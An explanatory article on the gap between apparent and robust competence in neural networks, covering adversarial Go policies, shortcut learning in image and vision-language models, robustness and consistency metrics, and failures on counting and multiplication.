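# Apparent and robust competence in deep learning systems

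## Apparent competence, robust competence and how the gap is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network has apparent competence if it succeeds on the cases its testers chose, and robust competence if it succeeds across the whole range of cases the skill should cover, including those that are unusual, reworded or designed to make it fail.

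A network can have apparent competence without robust competence. KataGo, a freely available program for the board game Go, beats human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a rival program against KataGo, and the rival won more than 97% of its games while KataGo was playing at well above human strength. Most amateurs can beat the rival, so no ranking by skill at Go fits all of these results. KataGo's record against professionals reflects its average-case performance, the success rate over typical inputs. Its record against the rival comes closer to worst-case performance, the success rate when each input is the hardest one allowed.

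### Training and testing

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. The first layer takes in numbers that encode an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results to the next. The last layer's numbers encode the answer, for example a probability for each breed of dog. Before training, the answers are useless because the weights are random.

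Training improves the weights in small steps. The training program runs an example with a known right answer through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from that answer. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next example. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained in the same way on text. The network receives a passage that breaks off, and the loss falls as it assigns more probability to the word that came next. Further training, much of it on human ratings of rival answers, turns this predictor into a chatbot, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe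 Institute, describes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026).

Any setting of the weights that lowers the average loss on the examples meets this procedure's criterion, even if it doesn't produce the skill the engineers have in mind.

To find out whether a network has done more than memorise, engineers hold back part of the data as a test set and score the network on it after training. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the average loss on a test set estimates the expected loss over the source of the data, and that a network with a low expected loss can still do arbitrarily badly on any single input. Testing on held-back data can reveal memorising, but not a habit that works throughout that source but fails elsewhere, because the test set has the same gaps as the training set.

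Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" appear often in contradictory pairs and almost never in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A network that treats "cat" as a sign of contradiction will score well on both the training and test data without having learned anything about contradiction. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, is a shortcut.

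Gardner and colleagues then had experts make small changes by hand to test items from ten language data sets, usually changing the right answer. The models of the day scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Those models are now obsolete, but the paper also describes a limitation that still applies to tests of this kind. They can show that a model hasn't learned a skill but can't confirm that it has, because nobody can write out every input near a given one. Ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

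A test set is an even weaker measure of competence when its items have leaked into the training data. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

### Familiar data, shifted data and the worst case

Accuracy on familiar data is the share of correct answers on a test set that comes from the same source as the training data. Most headline scores are measures of this kind.

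Accuracy under distribution shift is the share of correct answers a system gives when the inputs it receives in use differ from those it was trained on. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or customers start to phrase their requests differently. Researchers can also create shifts artificially, for instance by adding blur or noise to photographs, but *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports earlier findings that resistance to artificial shifts does not always carry over to natural ones.

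A model that is more accurate on familiar data is often more accurate on shifted data too, so a higher score on shifted data does not by itself show that a model is more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accounts for this by testing 204 image models and fitting a trend to the scores of the standard ones, whose makers had taken no special steps to make them robust. The trend predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, and the model's effective robustness is the amount by which its actual accuracy exceeds the prediction. If standard models with 80% accuracy on familiar photographs typically get 65% on shifted ones, a model that gets 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

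A model can rise above the trend without getting better at anything, if a change in training lowers its accuracy on familiar data and leaves its accuracy on shifted data the same. The paper therefore also measures whether the change raised accuracy on shifted data, which it calls relative robustness. Few image models of 2020 both rose above the trend and gained accuracy on shifted data, and none did both by a large margin.

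Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs on which the system stays right whatever change an opponent makes, within stated limits. The usual formula expresses the same idea as a loss, the adversarial risk. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of their method of training. In plain notation it reads:

E[ max over allowed changes d of loss( f(x + d), y ) ]

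Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is its right answer, and d is a change to the input. The network is f, so f(x + d) is its output on the altered input, and the loss measures how far that output is from y. "Max" means that the opponent picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. E is the average over inputs and answers drawn from the data source. The testers must decide which changes to allow. For photographs, they commonly let every pixel shift by a tiny amount, so that a person sees the same picture and y remains the right answer. For a question in words, they might allow all rewordings that keep its meaning.

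Adversarial risk reduces to the ordinary expected loss if the "max" is removed and x is left unchanged. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change causes an error, and worst-case accuracy is one minus that share.

A model's worst-case accuracy can be zero even when its average accuracy is high. For example, a model might answer 98% of prompts correctly on a test of 100 questions, each with 50 equivalent wordings. If all its errors come from two questions that it fails in every wording, its worst-case accuracy, meaning the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording, is also 98%. If it instead fails exactly one wording of each question, its worst-case accuracy is zero.

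The worst case is also much harder to measure. A random sample gives a fair estimate of an average, but finding the worst case requires a search, which may miss damaging changes. Measured worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, which can be far lower. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy against the attack in its original evaluation, and found that a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Such failures were common at the time. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly refuted most of the papers that proposed a defence.

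### Paired correctness

Another check takes less work and doesn't require an opponent. The tester asks the model every question in two wordings. Paired correctness is the share of questions that the model gets right both times.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, each asked in two wordings. It gets 60 right in both wordings, 15 wrong in both, and 25 right in only one. That makes 60 × 2 + 25 = 145 right answers out of 200, an accuracy of 72.5%. But only 60% of the questions are robustly correct, in the limited sense that the model got them right in both wordings.

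Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the range this kind of measure, which they call consistency, can take at a given accuracy. At 72.5% accuracy, the invented model's 55 wrong answers can fall in at most 55 different pairs, so at least 45 of the 100 pairs must be fully right. Its 145 right answers can complete at most 72 pairs. If the right answers fell at random over the 200 prompts, about 52 pairs would be complete. The model completes 60, which means that its errors cluster on particular questions.

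Johnson and Marasović turn the comparison into a score called relative consistency, which is the probability that the same number of right answers, distributed at random, would complete no more pairs than the model did. A pair is complete when both answers are right. In one of their examples, a model with 65% accuracy and 45 complete pairs out of 100 scores 93.0%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55 complete pairs scores 37.1%. The second model is the better one to use, but it completes fewer pairs than chance would predict from its accuracy. The score assumes that all questions are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović concede is false. Real tests contain easy questions that models answer correctly in any wording, so a high score is weaker evidence of a systematic grasp than it seems.

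A good test contains two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the two wordings mean the same thing, and the pair tests invariance, which is giving the same answer to two inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. A model can pass these pairs by ignoring details, so the second kind uses one small edit that reverses the answer. Johnson and Marasović cite a question about which of two plant genera has more species, and a second version that replaces "more" with "less". A model that ignores that word will get exactly one of the two right.

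Similar measures now exist for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a set of general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk. They repeated every task five times under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1 on a task, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. All 15 models had low overall scores. Because an agent that fails every time also scores 1, the measure has to be used alongside accuracy.

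Rabanser and colleagues also define prompt robustness, which is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models, and the newest generally showed modest improvement. Because the ratio compares two averages, it can hide changes on individual questions. In the invented example, 25 questions were answered correctly in only one of the two wordings. Suppose 13 of them were right in the original wording and 12 in the other. Accuracy is then 73% on the originals and 72% on the rewordings, so prompt robustness is almost 0.99, although the result changed on a quarter of the questions. Paired correctness does capture those changes.

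All these figures measure performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, while competence is the underlying capacity. A system may answer wrongly because it lacks that capacity or because it failed to meet some other demand of the test, and the score alone does not show which.

### The word "jagged"

The popular name for an uneven profile of this kind, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks related to inventing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work, worked about 25% faster and received higher ratings for quality. They did worse than consultants without AI on a brand-strategy case that required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with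 hints in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the hints. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the figures from the journal version of the paper: 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short course in prompting.

The "jagged technological frontier" separates tasks that AI can do well from tasks that it can't. It is jagged because tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides. The experimenters chose the brand case because it lay beyond the frontier, so their result shows that such tasks exist in ordinary professional work and that people fail to spot them, but not how common they are.

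In a post of 25 July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the adjective to the models themselves. He used "jagged intelligence" to describe how leading language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at very simple ones. As an example, he gave a model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 study, pointed Karpathy to it within minutes. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. Jagged intelligence now means a profile of ability in which success on one task predicts little about success on tasks that people see as similar. This differs a little from the meaning in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study, which described where AI helps people at work.

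Examples of specific failures go out of date quickly. Metz (April 2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, noted that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had listed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. He also reported a newer weakness, in which several chatbots recommended walking after being asked whether to walk or drive when taking a car to a repair shop 50 metres away.

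An economic model shows how both observations can hold at once. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats a system's knowledge as points scattered along a line of possible tasks. The system interpolates between these points, and its expected error is zero at each point and greatest midway between two. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. Doubling the knowledge points in the same way would reduce errors everywhere between them but leave their relative unevenness unchanged.

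That last result assumes that new knowledge arrives evenly along the line. Developers who found and filled the long spans first would get a smoother bridge. The gap between 5 metres and 6.8 metres arises only when a benchmark counts every span once regardless of length, so it is avoidable in principle. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions as users bring them would give the walker's figure, at least until those proportions changed.

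## Shortcut learning in image and vision-language models

A network can learn many shortcuts from photographs, because a picture of an object also shows the background, the lighting and the objects usually found near it. Any of these can predict the label in the training data, just as the word "cat" predicted contradiction in SNLI.

### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose an engineer trains a network to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. The animal's shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden or face the camera. The network's users photograph both animals in all sorts of places, so in their photographs the background gives the right answer only 50% of the time, while shape still gives it 90% of the time.

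The loss depends only on how well the answers match the labels, so it falls whether the network responds to grass or to cows. Grass is also easier to detect, because a few neighbouring pixels are enough to recognise a patch of green, whereas recognising a cow's outline requires combining information from across the picture. The network therefore tends to learn the background first.

Once a classifier has learned to use the background, learning shape reduces its loss by less. The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. The average loss per photograph is 0.69 for guessing, 0.20 for using the background alone, and 0.12 for using both features, if the two features' errors are independent.

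Learning shape as well doesn't solve the problem. Shape and background indicate different answers for 14% of the training photographs, and the background is right in about two thirds of those cases. A network therefore does best on the training data by following the background whenever the two conflict. Even if it has learned both features perfectly, it will then give the same answers as a network that has learned only the background, and shape will affect only its confidence.

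| What the network uses | Accuracy on training and test photographs | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Both, combined in the best way for the training data | 95% | 50% |

The cows in the test set are also on grass, so an engineer who compares the first two networks by test score will choose the one that does 40 percentage points worse in use.

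In this example the background is the better guide to the training labels, so even an ideal learner would rely on it. Real networks can also rely on a feature that is a worse guide but easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed this with artificial data containing two features. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so at most 90% of the time. The researchers made the shortcut easier to extract by amplifying its signal. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than a statistically ideal classifier would. Adding layers increased this bias, and networks without nonlinear steps showed little of it.

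The same thing happened with simple pictures of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape encoded one of the features. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. This may explain why networks can rely on the background, which fills most of a photograph, rather than the animal in front of it. Artificial data with two features is much simpler than real photographs, but the experiment shows that networks do not always favour the most predictive feature.

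### Early cases

Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the classic example of reaching right answers in the wrong way. He seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he was responding to tiny, unintended movements by his questioners. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the name to machines in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), after finding an image classifier that recognised photographs of horses partly by a copyright tag.

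Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a similar case in medical imaging, a network from 2018 that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images but not beside benign ones.

Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff placed on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. If, say, 30% of one hospital's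 scans showed pneumonia and 1% of another's did, a network could score well by recognising the hospital and learning little about lungs, but recognising those two hospitals would not help it with scans from a new one.

The ruler and the token were accidents of how people collected the data, and a careful engineer could remove them. Texture is harder to remove because it belongs to the object. People classify solid objects mainly by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and others tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with pictures whose shape and texture pointed to different answers. A standard network classified the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin as an elephant. Texture had predicted ImageNet's labels well enough that the network largely did not use overall shape.

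Training on photographs repainted in different artistic styles reduced networks' bias toward texture, because texture no longer predicted the label but shape still did. Removing this shortcut does not remove others. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) note that networks trained this way coped better with distorted images, but would probably be no better at resisting tiny, deliberate alterations.

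### The general account and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues argue that many of these failures are instances of one problem. They classify the rules a network might learn by the data on which each rule works. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others work on the training data but fail on a test set from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails when the data change, whereas the intended rule still works.

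One demonstration of shortcut learning used drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched the shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the shapes' positions instead of their appearance. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network therefore had no way to work out from those pictures which rule was intended.

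More data from the same source doesn't determine which rule a network learns either, because the added pictures also show cows on grass. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the choice between rules depends on the combination of the network's architecture, its training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, could not have used the position of the stars and moons so easily.

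A weakness of the account is that the intended rule depends on what people want from the system, and nobody can write that rule down for a complex task. People therefore find a shortcut only when someone thinks of a test that separates it from the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues recommend making such tests routine. They also adapt a maxim from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. They give the example of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

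A related problem arises when several rules fit the data equally well and training settles on one more or less by chance. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use. In the cow example, the background is an ordinary shortcut when it is right 95% of the time, because the test then favours the wrong network. If the background were right only 90% of the time, a network that used it and a network that used shape would tie at 90% on the test but still be 40 points apart in use. The random starting weights might then decide which network the engineer got.

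Funke and colleagues showed how hard it is to find out which rule a network has learned. They trained one to tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting line segments. It was right 99.95% of the time on new pictures of the same kind, while people scored 88% in a similar task in which the pictures were shown only briefly. They then tested the network on 15 variations without retraining it. Its accuracy stayed high for curved outlines and outlines with more sides, but fell almost to chance when the lines changed in colour or thickness. People were right 91% of the time when the lines were white instead of black.

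To look for a possible shortcut, Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could use only patches 33 pixels wide, too small to follow an outline around the picture. It still reached nearly 90% accuracy. The distracting lines were all long, so the network could identify an open outline from a short line with a loose end. But the second network failed on one variation that the original handled well, so the original must have used some other rule. The experiment showed that the task didn't require following an outline, but not how the original network solved it. The researchers also warn that the original network's failures don't prove that it lacked the concept of a closed outline.

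### Counting altered versions of familiar objects

The networks in these cases assigned labels from a fixed list. A vision-language model instead answers questions about a picture in words. Its vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. The language model was trained on a large amount of text about the world, which creates a new source of shortcuts because the model may produce the usual answer to a question without using the picture.

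Ordinary tests can reward shortcuts. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about images, without receiving the images.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong, for instance by giving a dog a fifth leg, adding a stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a piece from a chessboard. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures, and 76% of their answers matched the usual fact about the object or the pattern around it.

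Even the 17% average overstates how well the models did, because one of the test's seven parts consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%. Without that part, the average is about 11%. The models did worst on animals and on game boards with an extra or missing row or column, scoring about 2% on each.

The pictures were unambiguous to people. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers. Those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 94% of the time. With a fifth of a second, they were right 50% of the time and gave the animal's usual number of legs 34% of the time. The volunteers were tested only on the animals, so their accuracy can't be compared with the models' overall average.

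GPT-5, released in August 2025 and the strongest of the general-purpose models that Vo and colleagues tested, scored 31% overall. Its progress was very uneven, with about 85% accuracy on altered chess positions and about 5% on animals' legs. Developers have since replaced these models, but researchers were still studying the problem in May 2026, when *CounterCount* (2026) aimed to diagnose "knowledge bias" in how vision-language models count.

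### Visual tasks for young children

When a model counts the legs on a picture of a five-legged dog, its knowledge that dogs have four legs conflicts with the image. Chen and colleagues tried to design a test that doesn't depend on prior knowledge. Its 388 questions draw on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. The tasks include finding two identical figures, following one line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and picturing a solid shape from another side. The researchers discarded images that depended on reading text or on cultural knowledge, and two experts had to agree that each answer followed from the picture.

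Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and the next best was about 15 points behind. In a smaller pilot comparison with children, Gemini trailed six-year-olds by about 20%. The same model family had scored 92.8% on MMMU, the college-level test. The results for individual tasks were as uneven as the contrast between the two tests:

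| Task in BabyVision | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the figure that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Find the matching shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% | 2.9% |
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| Follow lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |

Gemini scored much higher than GPT-5.2 on most of these tasks but much lower on line following. Each row is based on only a few questions, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gaps.

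The models may have struggled partly because they had to answer in words. People usually solve a maze by drawing the route rather than describing it. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions for models that produce images, which could answer by drawing on the picture. These models showed promise at following lines and spotting differences, which the models that answered in words had struggled with, but they were still unreliable.

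### Shortcuts and failures to resolve the image

A model that miscounts legs may have taken a shortcut, or it may have failed to make out the legs. The two explanations predict different errors. A shortcut should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, and removing the cue that triggers it should reduce the errors. A model that can't make out the legs should give scattered wrong answers, and should do worse when the legs are small in the image.

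The leg-counting errors seem to come mostly from a shortcut, since the five models gave the usual number of legs in 94% of their answers. Across all seven parts of the test, tripling the width of the images raised accuracy only from 15% to 18%, while writing the subject's name above the picture lowered it by about 4 points. The background helps a model recognise the subject, and removing it raised accuracy from 17% to 38%.

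That last result also shows the limits of the explanation. Without the background, the share of answers that matched the expected wrong one fell from 76% to 35%, but other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so models that stopped giving the expected answer often still miscounted. Size also mattered. The models were right about an altered logo 18% of the time on shoes but less than 1% of the time on cars, where the logo takes up much less of the picture.

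Vo and colleagues examined one small open model to find where the information was lost. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the vision encoder's output, and it was right 95% of the time. The full model did no better than chance and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The researchers conclude that the encoder registers the extra leg and the language model overrides it. However, an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned a shortcut, detecting traces of editing instead of the extra leg. The full model was also right only 66% of the time at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no usual answer, so overriding may not explain all of its errors on the animals.

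Both explanations can also be true of the same error, because weak vision makes the shortcut more useful. Suppose one dog in 1,000 in the training data had five legs, and a model miscounted four legs as five in 5% of cases. Nearly all its counts of five would be mistakes, so it would lower its average loss by ignoring them and answering "four". The volunteers showed a milder version of this, giving the usual number much more often when they had little time to look.

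If that is right, a model that locates each leg before it counts should do much better. Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting function marks the position of every item, counted the animals' legs correctly 74% of the time, compared with 2% for the five much larger models, but it scored zero on the test's patterned grids. Telling the larger models to locate each leg first made almost no difference, so Moondream-2B's advantage in counting legs seems to come from its training, although it also differs from the other models in many other ways.

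Most of the BabyVision failures are harder to explain as shortcuts of this kind. A tangle of lines has no well-known answer that a model could have learned from text. Chen and colleagues report that models lose track of a curve where it crosses another, which suggests that they fail to extract or retain what is in the picture.

Advertisements usually show watches set to about ten past ten, so a model that relied on this pattern to read analogue clocks would give that time too often. If a model couldn't make out the hands, it would give many different wrong times. A score that counts only right and wrong answers would not distinguish these two failures, so a useful clock test has to record which wrong times the model gives.

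## Failures on elementary procedures such as multiplication and counting

Language models also miscount in plain text, where there is no picture to misread. Many chatbots used to answer incorrectly when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The question is harder than it looks because the model does not receive the word as individual letters.

### Letters and tokens

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The model reads and writes each token as a single unit. If the tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. A person would face a similar task if they had to count the r's in the English names of 3, 4 and 30 from the figures alone.

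The model must therefore have learned how each token is spelled, which ordinary text seldom states. This knowledge of spelling is an auxiliary demand of a letter-counting test, something the test requires besides the skill it is meant to measure. A model can avoid this problem by first writing the word with a space between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If it can run code, it can count the letters with a one-line program.

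Tokenisation can also make arithmetic harder. A tokeniser may cut 12345 into "123" and "45", so that digits with the same place value in two numbers don't line up. But networks can fail at multiplication even when every digit has its own token.

### Why the middle digits are hard

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a column of digit pairs plus a carry from the column to its right. For 367 × 248, the columns are:

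| Column | Products of digit pairs | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×8 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 6×8, 7×4 | 76 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 3×8, 6×4, 7×2 | 62 | 8 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Thousands | 3×4, 6×2 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The answer is 91,016. Its hundreds digit depends on the three products of digits in its own column and, through the carry, on the three products to the right. All six digits of the two numbers therefore affect it, whereas only two affect the units digit. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 products of digits.

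In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects training, using small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention mechanism brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The main models had two layers with four attention units each, and learned from 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. They had to write the answer directly, starting with the units digit.

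One model was trained on only the questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and longer training didn't help. A 12-layer model did no better. Both models learned the digits at each end of the answer but never the four middle digits, from the thousands to the millions.

A second two-layer model answered all 1,000 test multiplications correctly. Its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. The researchers removed a few more tokens of these steps on each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. The model therefore had to learn to do the steps internally.

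Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful model worked. In its first layer, each attention unit combined one digit from each number and stored information about their product at the position of a later token. To produce each digit of the answer, the second layer retrieved the products needed for that digit from those positions. The researchers could also closely estimate each column's total, including the carry, from the model's internal numbers, but their estimates from the failed model were much worse. Changing an early digit of the question also had too little effect on the middle digits of the failed model's answer.

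These differences suggested a remedy. The researchers trained a new two-layer model without any written steps, but also had it predict the column's total at each digit of the answer. This model got 99% of answers right. A two-layer transformer can therefore represent the procedure, but ordinary training settled on weights that handle only the easy digits, and small adjustments to those weights didn't lead to a solution for the rest. The remedy has limited use because an engineer must already know which intermediate quantity matters.

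*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires information from distant positions only because the numbers are written in a single line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights is enough. This explains the difficulty well, but chatbots still face it because they receive numbers as a line of tokens.

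The study covered in UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* names GPT-4 and Llama-3.2 90B as models that failed at four-digit multiplication, and notes that some recent commercial models solve such problems, possibly by using tools. The article claims more broadly that even state-of-the-art systems fail.

Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, helps current models with these procedures. A model that writes out each column's total can look back at it when it needs the carry, much as a person does on paper. A calculator or a short program also helps, because the model then only has to enter the right numbers.

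The best-known earlier study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested models on multiplication and on puzzles that chain many small calculations. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, take it to suggest that language models lack the expressive power to compute such chains, and reply that chain of thought provably extends what a transformer can compute. However, a model that can carry out every step may still make a mistake on one of them.

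### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and ten disks need 1,023.

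| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of completing ten disks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

On a test of single-step questions, the models in the first two rows would score less than one percentage point apart, although the second can complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

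They also tested whether the assumptions hold. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know any facts. When they answered without intermediate steps, all but the smallest models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If accuracy per step were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result.

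Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became, including the larger ones. This is probably because models learn from text to continue in the manner of what came before, and another error is a plausible continuation of a record full of errors.

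Versions of Qwen3 that wrote a chain of thought before each answer did not have this problem. They stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their chains of thought did not refer back to those totals.

Chain of thought also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could do 2,176 while getting at least 80% of the final sums right, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models, but the gaps between them were far larger than one would have expected from most benchmarks of the time.

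Raju and Netrapalli also found that the formula for independent errors fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over the length of a task, and that the model writes a wrong token once their combined size crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to:

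accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

In this formula, c is the length of the task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of 100 steps. If errors were independent, it would succeed 71% of the time at 50 steps and 25% at 200. The formula instead gives 94% at 50 steps and 16% at 200. Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply than it would with independent errors, so a gradual build-up of noise can look like a sudden loss of ability.

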